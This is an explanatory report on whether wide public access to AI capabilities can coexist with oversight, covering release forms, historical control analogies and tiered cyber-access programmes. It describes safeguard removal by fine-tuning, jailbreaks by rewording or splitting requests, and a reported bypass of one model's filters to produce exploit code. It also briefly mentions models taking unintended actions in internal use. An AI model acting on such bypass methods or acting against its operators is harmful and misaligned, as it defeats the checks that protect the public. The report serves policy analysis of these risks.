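# Whether wide access to AI capability can be separated from loss of control

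## What wide access and control mean

Access to AI is wide when a large and varied population can use a capability such as writing software or solving hard mathematics. Control is the power to see how people use the capability, refuse particular uses, withdraw access and correct the system. Control is lost when no accountable body, whether a company or a regulator, can exercise those powers effectively. One view is that spreading access inevitably leads to this loss, while another is that the outcome depends on how developers and governments arrange access.

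People have practical reasons to want both wide access and control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists what the public gains when anyone can download a model. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of a language that large firms neglect can adapt the model to it. The framework also notes that outsiders can remove a model's safeguards, the measures that stop people from using it for harm, and that no central party can then answer for what the copies do.

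### Weights, training and running a model

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, the developer's software feeds the network an enormous amount of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer ends up with a file of numbers, which is easy to copy.

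Fine-tuning is a further round of training that starts from finished weights and costs much less than the original training. A company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading them. Developers also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo that training.

Running a model means loading its weights into the memory of suitable chips and computing an answer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta lets people download. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 405 gigabytes and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. At early 2025 prices of about $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000, not including the server. Smaller models need less hardware. One version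 of DeepSeek's R1 has 8 billion weights and runs on a personal computer. DeepSeek made it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

### Forms of release

A developer with a finished model has to decide who can use it and how. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Five forms of access matter most for control.

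The tightest form of access is internal use, where only the developer's own staff run the model. Release to vetted partners is the next tightest. Zhang (2026) records in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns and restricted it to a programme called Project Glasswing. Vetting determines who gets the model, but those partners may get either an account on the developer's servers or the weights themselves.

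Public hosted access lets anyone who signs up use the model, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights.

A fourth form has no level of its own on Solaiman's scale. The developer sends an encrypted copy of the weights to a machine that the customer owns. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents the customer should not be able to read or alter.

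The last kind of access is open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" instead, because developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data or code, so nobody else could rebuild the model from scratch.

### Holding, using and having a say

People who call for wide access may be asking to hold a copy of a model, to use one, or to have a say over how everyone uses it. People can use a hosted model without holding a copy, and they can hold a copy without being able to use it. For example, someone can download Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of its day, but cannot run it on an ordinary home computer. Solaiman and colleagues focus on this second gap in their paper, arguing that release makes a model available, but money, hardware and skill determine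 who can use it. In this report, wide access means that many people can use a model, whether or not they hold a copy.

Having a say over how AI is used is different from having access to it. A person who holds a model's weights is free to use the model but has no power over what other holders do with it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people in the industry used the word "democratisation" for four separate goals: wider use, wider participation in development, a wider spread of profits, and wider influence over governance. The first three spread AI or its proceeds to more people. The fourth may do the opposite, because a public with real influence can choose restrictions, as societies already do with certain medicines. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people need one, and it can also find new toxins, so a public might prefer that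 a small licensed group run it and that everyone share the resulting medicines. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise reserves the word "democratic" for AI shaped by collective decisions, not AI that is merely open and accessible.

### A capability and the models that have it

In July 2025, closed models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with open weights, and Zhang reports that it would also have won gold if it had competed. After that release, neither Google nor OpenAI could have made AI with that level of mathematical ability unavailable by switching off its own model.

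People can sometimes reproduce a capability from a published description alone. Google researchers once described a way of cloning styles in generated images but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Within 11 days, as Seger and colleagues recount, one person had reproduced the method on Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, and then published the code. A developer can therefore control its own model for as long as it keeps the weights to itself, but it controls the capability only until someone else can supply it.

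### The four powers

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot for help breaking into a company's network. The provider can see the request, refuse it and close the account. If the model answers a request it should have refused, the provider can change the filter or the model for every user at once. The table shows which of these powers the developer has under each form of release.

| Form of release | See | Refuse | Withdraw | Correct |
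|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted partners, hosted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted partners with the weights | What partners report | By contract | By contract | If partners install the fix |
| Public hosted access | Requests and answers | Yes, with gaps | Yes | Yes, for everyone |
| Encrypted copy on a customer's machine | What the design reports back | By rules built into the protected software | If the copy needs a key that expires | If the copy must take updates |
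| Open weights | No | By licence only | No | If users adopt the new version |

A "yes" for hosted access needs qualifying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that users still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The provider sees the conversation, but it also has what Tse and colleagues call a narrow view of how people actually use the answers afterwards. The system still works despite these gaps, and the provider can keep fixing them.

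A developer that releases a model's weights can patch almost nothing afterwards, but some control remains. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people publish code and models, can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not anyone who already has a copy or knows where to find one. Licences can also forbid certain uses. Meta's licence terms ruled out military purposes, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work, which Özcan and colleagues cite as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers for paying customers has all four powers over them, but a customer it turns away can go to another host or rent chips and run the model independently.

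### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Much of the AI safety literature uses "loss of control" differently, to mean that an AI system acts against its operators and nobody can bring it back under control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase this way and says this would require an AI system that can undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts this danger and the misuse of open-weight models under separate headings.

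Some claims about open release are confusing unless the two meanings are kept apart. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, by which they mean an AI system escaping human oversight, out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Yet their framework starts from the fact that open release removes the developer's ability to gate, monitor and roll back a model, which is loss of control in the governance sense. The two can overlap, since a person might deliberately set an AI system to escape oversight, and nobody could withdraw downloaded weights from that person. But the dispute over wide access is about whether society can still govern how people use AI, and from here on "loss of control" means the loss of that ability.

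### Four combinations

Access can be wide or narrow, and control kept or lost. All four combinations occur.

ChatGPT combines wide access with control, whereas Mythos, under Anthropic's initial restrictions, combined narrow access with control. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced more than one billion active users less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* gives the same figure for weekly ChatGPT users, many of them on a free tier partly funded by advertising. The company's count has since risen to 1.2 billion, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that it can include one person more than once if they have several accounts or devices. Even after a large reduction for double counting, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and all their requests go to a hosted service that can refuse them.

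With small open-weight models, wide access normally comes with loss of control. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. DeepSeek can publish an improved version of the R1 model that runs on a personal computer, but it cannot make anyone switch to it.

In the remaining case, access is narrow but control is lost. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case, to prevent misuse. Access was narrow, but Meta's control already depended on everyone who had the file behaving well. After about a week someone leaked it, and access became wide as well. If a thief stole a model's weights and kept them private, access would stay narrow but the developer would permanently lose control of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no such theft was known to have been confirmed up to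 December 2025. A developer can also lose some control over a model whose weights never leave the company. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that during the company's own tests and everyday work its models had done things nobody intended.

Wide access to a particular model doesn't have to end control over its use. ChatGPT is open to the public, but OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers and can still restrict how the model is used. Nor does a short list of users necessarily keep a model safe, since LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta shared them with approved researchers. In both cases, the number of users mattered less than where the weights were.

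ChatGPT refutes only the simplest version of the claim, because it is an example of one company's models at one time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model can do what a hosted one does, people can use it instead, and the host's four powers don't apply to them. Someone who thinks the link is necessary can therefore concede that wide access to a particular model need not mean loss of control, and argue that wide access to a capability eventually does. The billion people who use ChatGPT also depend on a company's permission, which it can withdraw, so this kind of access won't satisfy anyone who wanted to hold a model or have a say in the rules.

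## The argument that wide access must end control

Anyone who thinks wide access to a capability must end control over it has to explain two things. One is why the capability can't simply stay on a few companies' servers. The other is why losing control of a model means losing control of what people do with it. Six premises together would cover both:

1. Wide use of a capability requires wide possession of the weights.
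2. Whoever has the weights can remove the limits on what the model will do.
3. Whoever runs a model can do so unobserved.
4. What one developer withholds soon reaches the same people anyway, through theft, imitation or independent work.
5. Nobody can stop a person who has the weights from running them, because the hardware is ordinary.
6. If many people can use a capability without limit, observation or any means of stopping them, nobody can govern its effects.

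Premises 2, 3 and 5 together imply that nobody has the four powers that make up control. If holders can strip out limits, nobody can refuse a use or make a correction last. If they can run the model unobserved, nobody can see what they do with it, and if nobody can stop them, nobody can withdraw access. Premise 6 then extends the claim from the model to society. The argument needs this step because governments manage the effects of many things they cannot switch off, as when police arrest people who stab someone with a kitchen knife.

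### How the premises fit together

Premises 1 and 4 each give a reason to expect that a great many people will have the weights, so possession stays narrow only if both are false. If premise 1 is true, a developer that wants many users has to hand out copies. ChatGPT is good evidence against premise 1, because many people use it without having its weights. But if premise 4 is true, those users can soon get the weights of an equally capable model from someone else.

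The rest of the argument needs every one of its steps:

(1 or 4) and 2 and 3 and 5 and 6 → loss of control

Refuting any one of premises 2, 3, 5 and 6 therefore defeats the argument, though it doesn't prove that control survives. A regulator that could watch every use of a model but couldn't limit or stop any of those uses would have only one of the four powers.

Premise 4 also makes premises 2 and 3 harder to refute. Suppose a developer learns to publish weights whose limits nobody can remove. If a rival releases an equally capable model without such limits, people who want to avoid them will use that model instead. The same goes for a model that reports how people use it. As long as capabilities spread, a safeguard built into a model works only if every developer with that capability adopts it, including those who don't want to cooperate. Controls on chips depend less on developers' goodwill,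 because the same chip can run anyone's model. Defences against harm, such as better software security, don't depend on it.

Premise 4 creates a problem for people who use the argument to oppose wide access. If a withheld capability soon reaches everyone, narrow access doesn't preserve control either, and a developer that keeps its model private only gains time. Wide access would then matter mainly because it might speed up the spread, for instance by giving rivals more outputs to train models on.

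### Logical, technical and political necessity

The "must" in "wide access must end control" can mean several things. The link isn't logically necessary, because a capability can be widely used while someone still controls it, as ChatGPT is for now.

A technical necessity would mean that, given how computers work, nobody can build a system that allows wide access without loss of control. Premises 2 and 3 are mostly technical claims, and a system that withstood serious attack would refute them. A political necessity would mean that engineers could build such a system, but companies and governments wouldn't adopt or maintain it because of its cost, their rivalry or their distrust of whoever would run it. Premise 4 is largely political, because a capability would spread much more slowly if every capable developer agreed to withhold it and guarded its weights well. Premise 5 is partly technical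 and partly political, since it depends on what hardware a model needs and on whether governments are willing to restrict that hardware.

A successful laboratory demonstration can refute a technical claim without refuting the political one, so a measure against any of the premises has to work both technically and politically.

### Why limits might fail once copies are out

Much of the reasoning behind premises 2 and 4 appeared in an earlier dispute over pirated music and films. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues considered whether technical protection could stop people from copying digital goods. All four worked at Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in such protection working. They assumed that some users will obtain any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, that users will copy an item if they can and if it interests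 them, and that fast connections link users.

If these assumptions hold, a protection system has to be perfect. Even if most people can't break it, one expert can, and can then pass the unprotected copy to everyone else. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker named this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model in *DarkNet* (2002). The same reasoning applies to open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that once someone has fine-tuned a model to remove its safeguards, that person can share the altered version with many other users.

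However, Biddle and colleagues limited their claim to goods that thousands or millions of practically anonymous people receive. They excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. The unreleased weights of an AI company are an industrial secret, so the paper supports premise 2 for open models but gives no reason to think that thieves will obtain closed ones. But AI is in one respect harder to contain than music, because a second laboratory can develop the same skill at mathematics without copying any file, whereas nobody independently composes the same hit song.

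Open release is also irreversible. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can still publish a model it has withheld for too long, but cannot withdraw one it published too early. They therefore recommend that tests for dangerous capabilities trigger precautions earlier when a developer plans an open release. If someone discovers a dangerous use for a model a year after its release, everyone who downloaded it can try that use. Irreversibility does not by itself make a release harmful, because nobody needs to recall a model that can do nothing dangerous.

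The cost of running the largest open-weight models is a reason to doubt premise 5. Tse and colleagues expect the added risk of misuse from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because of that cost and the expertise required. This barrier weakens as smaller models improve.

### Why nobody might be able to govern the effects

The best-known argument for something like premise 6 concerns technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb using only glass, metal and a battery. He then goes through the ways a government could respond.

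Secrecy fails because the physicist who makes the discovery won't persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining spreads the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the displaced students and professors would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would discover it independently. Bostrom's reasoning here closely matches premise 4. Confiscating the materials also fails, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere, which is premise 5 in its most extreme form. Threats of punishment stop most people, but not those who don't care what happens to them.

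Real history went better because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons. Advanced AI chips are much easier to obtain than plutonium but much harder than glass, so neither version of the story shows whether premise 5 holds for AI.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation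 he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

The number of people with access matters because, in a large enough group, many people will have even a very rare motive. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction no matter what they were threatened with. That is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion, and more than 1,000 among a billion users of an AI service if those users resemble everyone else.

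Bostrom also explains why reducing this number might not help much. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, going from 1,000 to 500 achieves almost nothing. He estimates that halving the group would lower the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. By contrast, halving the number of fraudsters should roughly halve the amount of fraud. An imperfect control on AI is therefore worth having against fraud, but may be nearly useless against a weapon that needs only one determined user. Premise 6 is false for most of what people do with AI, and whether it is true for anything depends on how much destruction a model can help one person cause.

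Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also says that a period of vulnerability can end when someone invents an affordable protection, and that for some dangers, a society can let people use a technology without owning it. For example, a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers could get DNA without having their own synthesis machines.

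His more general remedy is policing that stops people before they act. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software scans the recordings for signs of danger. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 percent of global output. He doesn't endorse this, and says the strong objections to it need to be weighed separately. But the scenario suggests that premise 6 is partly a political claim, because even if the effects of a dangerous capability could in principle be governed, people might reject the only methods that worked.

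### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are the clearest success among past attempts to combine use with control. They are coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the original motive was to prevent unauthorised use by America's allies. Under NATO arrangements, allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs on board. On one inspection, American officials found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of a loaded plane, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle.

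With the locks in place, an ally could have the bomb on its aircraft while the United States kept the code. The engineers put the lock deep inside the weapon, and in later versions too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock would disable the bomb. So whoever holds a thing can't always remove the limits on its use.

Separating possession from use is much harder with a file. Tampering with a bomb can ruin it, but someone who ruins a copy of a model's weights can make another and try again. The bombs also sat on guarded bases, and an ally could not easily get an unlocked one elsewhere. The locks separated possession from use among a small number of governments, which falls well short of wide access. Even then progress was slow. The American military resisted the locks at first, and in 1981 about half of its nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

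### The degraded GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) had far more users. The American military operated the satellites, and anyone with a receiver could use the public signal for free. A White House fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), put the number of users at more than four million. To keep an advantage over enemies who might use the system, the military varied the timing of the satellites' clocks. This limited the public signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres, while military receivers with the right keys were accurate to about 21 metres.

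The United States therefore had a widely used service and a control over how well it worked for the public. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) concluded that this control was failing because users had found a way to correct the signal. A ground station at a precisely known position can compare that position with the one the satellites give, work out the error and broadcast the correction to nearby receivers. Commercial correction services were already available worldwide. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were building their own correction networks because ships and aircraft needed the accuracy, so government agencies were paying to remove errors that the government itself had added. Russia was also completing GLONASS, a rival system with no deliberate errors.

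The committee argued that any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also obtain the corrections, and called the degradation "a strategy that ultimately will fail". It recommended jamming signals in the area of a conflict instead. President Clinton ended the practice in 2000. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* cites the benefits to civilian users and the minimal impact on national security expected in threat assessments, and notes that the military had shown it could deny the signals in a particular region. A US government page, *Selective Availability*, records that in 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

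GPS supports premise 4, since people got the withheld accuracy from other suppliers without breaking the military's encryption. But the military kept some control, because it still had its encrypted signal and could jam the public one where it was fighting. Jamming works because a receiver has to keep receiving a signal. Similarly, a provider can cut off users of a hosted AI model because they depend on a connection to it, but it can't do this to someone running a model on their own computer.

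### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while letting the police listen in when the law allowed it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how it worked. Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key in two and gave one part to an agency in the Commerce Department and the other to an agency in the Treasury. Police with a court order could obtain both parts, combine them and decrypt the calls.

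In principle, people could use strong encryption without the state losing its ability to monitor them, but few bought products containing the chip, and the government could not compel private buyers to use it. AT&T was the only company to produce a complete product, a telephone device that cost more than $1,000. By early 1996 it had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 units of that line, including some models without the chip.

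Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access to it. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Blaze writes that the scheme would probably have failed even without this flaw. A database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for spies and criminals. The scheme also required special hardware at a time when ordinary software could encrypt messages at almost no cost, and many people did not trust the government with their keys. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules it had used to pressure manufacturers.

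The government persuaded AT&T to replace an earlier device that gave the police no access, but it could not persuade every developer of encryption software to cooperate. Fixing the chip would have answered a technical objection but not the political ones.

Later events count against premise 6, since strong encryption spread and police investigations continued. Blaze reports that in the latest annual figures, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could often get the unencrypted text from a computer at one end of the conversation. These figures predate the messaging apps that now encrypt by default. They also concern people the police already suspected, so they are less reassuring about someone whom nobody suspects and who needs to succeed only once.

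### Copy protection

Film studios gave their customers more than the other controllers did. Customers owned both the encrypted film, on a DVD, and a licensed player that contained what it needed to decrypt it. The studios relied on the player's design and on the law to prevent copying. Hackers broke the system, and their code spread around the world on websites and T-shirts, despite an American law against it.

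Biddle and colleagues thought the important question was whether breaking one device helps people break the others. They called a system with this weakness "break once, break everywhere", and their main example was DVD protection. They observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system used up to then. They were equally doubtful about proposals to make all players check for a hidden mark in the music or film. They expected customers to prefer players without the check and people to replace any check that ran in software. A check built into hardware would be obsolete within days, while its owner would keep the machine for years. Controls attached to AI chips may have similar weaknesses, although a large model needs much more hardware than a song, which plays on almost any device.

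The law had more success against the people who distributed copies. Legal threats closed the central servers that offered music files. Napster left the files on its users' own computers but kept a central index, and court orders effectively closed it too. Biddle and colleagues expected file sharing to survive in small groups of friends, but said that even weak protection would work well if those groups stayed isolated. How much protection achieves therefore depends on how fast copies travel, which is why the word "soon" matters in premise 4.

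The studios lost control of copying but still made a great deal of money from DVDs. Biddle and colleagues concluded that sellers should compete with piracy on convenience and price. Hosted AI services can do the same, and most people will probably stay with them if they are cheaper and easier to use than a downloaded model. A film studio does well if most of its customers pay, but a government worried about mass destruction has to think about the few people who have a reason to leave and will do so even if the hosted service is more convenient.

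### The premise each measure attacks

Structured access and federated deployment both target premise 1. Structured access lets people use a model without having its weights, while federated deployment has a limited number of independent holders run the model for everyone else. Removing dangerous abilities before publishing the weights targets premise 2, because a holder who lifted every restriction would still have no dangerous abilities to use. Secure enclaves also target premise 2, by keeping customers from altering the copy they run. Usage attestation targets premise 3 by producing evidence of use that an outsider can check. Protecting weights from theft and making outputs harder to imitate target premise 4, but they don't prevent independent work. Compute-level controls target premise 5, and they may also weaken premise 4 by slowing rivals who want to train models. Defences against harmful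 effects target premise 6, and they are the only measures here that would still work if all the other premises were true.

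## Structured access: use without possession

Premise 1 is that wide use of a capability requires wide possession of the weights. Hosted chatbots are evidence against it, because people use them without having the weights, but most of what people ask a chatbot is harmless. A capability that can do serious damage, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, is a harder test. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that a developer could still control such a capability by limiting both what users can do with the model and their ability to copy or change it.

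### Information and tools

A model's weights are information that people can inspect and copy, but they are also a tool that can write an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. A developer that publishes the weights gives away both, while one that keeps them on a server can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this to giving someone a keycard for certain rooms in a building.

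Much of the earlier debate about responsible publication treated AI research as information and asked which parts developers should withhold. Shevlane argues that selective disclosure works well for facts, because a government can reveal one fact about its arsenal and keep another secret. It works badly for know-how, which has both good and bad uses. There is no "sweet spot" where users know enough to do only beneficial things, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it however they like.

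His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. The researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the model without restriction. At best, this screened people by persistence, which is a poor guide to their intentions.

Structured access relies on two kinds of control. One kind, use controls, governs who may use a system and for what. A developer can build these into the software, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests, or into the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want customers to use its model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away anyone who plans to use the model that way.

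Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. Without them, a customer could retrain the model until it stopped refusing, or build a new version that never refused. The obvious protections are to keep the weights private and secure the servers. A developer can also cap requests per customer, which makes distillation harder. Shevlane thinks both kinds of control can work to some extent on a customer's own machine, but he calls this an uphill struggle because the developer can't watch what happens there.

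### One request through a hosted service

Suppose an engineer wants to check that her company has fixed a publicly known flaw in its software. One way is to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and see whether it still works, but a criminal would want the same code.

The provider has to know who the engineer is before she starts work. Anyone can open an ordinary account, but she must apply for one with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification and legal attestations among the company's conditions. From September 2026 the company also required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make a vetted account harder to steal. A notice from Anthropic (2026) to an approved customer ties the approval to one organisation's ID, so an engineer who signs in from a personal workspace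 meets the usual restrictions.

Her access tier then determines how the service treats the request. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example. When a user with an ordinary account requested an exploit, the service flagged the request or offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a company runs an affected version. A user with a vetted account got a working demonstration, but was also refused when the next request was to try the exploit on a live system. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group under stricter checks, carried out that request.

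Filters, usually smaller AI systems called classifiers, check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Fable models, the service typically passes it to a less capable model and tells the user.

If a request gets past the filters, the model may still refuse because of its training. In August 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them with the filters on and 2.0 percent for customers in a vetted tier called Daybreak Blue, who use it without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only in the stricter Daybreak Red tier, completed 95.0 percent. For these requests, access to a different model made far more difference than removing the filters.

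The engineer gets her exploit without ever having the model's weights. The provider may keep a log of the exchange and search it for patterns that no single message reveals. If it finds misuse, it can suspend the account. Even for vetted users, Anthropic's notice excludes activities such as developing ransomware.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tested this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners reached the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud company's platform, so they could use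 it without receiving the weights.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but verifying and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, all of which had to meet the company's security requirements. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

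Access for two hundred organisations is still narrow. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need advanced cyber capabilities. It wanted to offer these capabilities to everyone, but said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards yet.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had judged such a model too dangerous for general use. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

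Anthropic explained the change by saying that months of work had made the safeguards robust enough. It had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch. It had also decided to accept many false alarms, which probably explains much of the turnaround. On 2 June the company had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, but the ones it released on 9 June gave up much of that precision. They diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, along with requests that resembled hacking or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Even so, they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

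Anthropic also reported more than 1,000 hours of testing in a programme that paid outsiders to find weaknesses. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the company reported that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt, which is a reason not to read too much into the programme's result.

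The same division continues with the current models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use, and which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. On one test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent, so the public version's safeguards barely reduced its performance there.

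Hosting therefore gives developers something close to the balance between access and control that Shevlane couldn't find in selective disclosure. Anthropic can let the public use a model for ordinary programming while letting only a vetted few use the same model for hacking. But this means wide access to Fable doesn't include everything the model can do. Structured access has so far kept control of the most dangerous abilities partly by limiting who can use them.

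### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI initially gave access to more people than Anthropic did. In April 2026 it opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers, whereas Anthropic, according to Neowin, limited access to a few companies. OpenAI's Daybreak programme accepts approved individuals as well as organisations.

OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. When it launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, it at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. GPT-6 Cyber had received a "Critical" rating for its abilities, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026), while OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower.

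Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In August it extended Mythos 5's abilities to more defenders through security companies' products (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). By October its *Cyber Verification Program* had three access tiers instead of one. Both companies now sort customers into several levels and reserve the most permissive models for those they have checked most carefully.

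### The suspension of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive, an order used to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. It required the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

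The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards in the same way, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

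Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed that it mattered. It tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also argued that the researchers had only breached a safety margin. It had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a small breach would reach routine defensive work before anything dangerous. Anthropic said that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, no leading developer could release anything new.

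The company had a lot of money at stake, and most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from its own account. But the comparison with weaker models is a strong point in its favour. If those models could do the same thing, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Some of the foreign and domestic partners in Glasswing still had no access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was negotiating with the government to readmit them.

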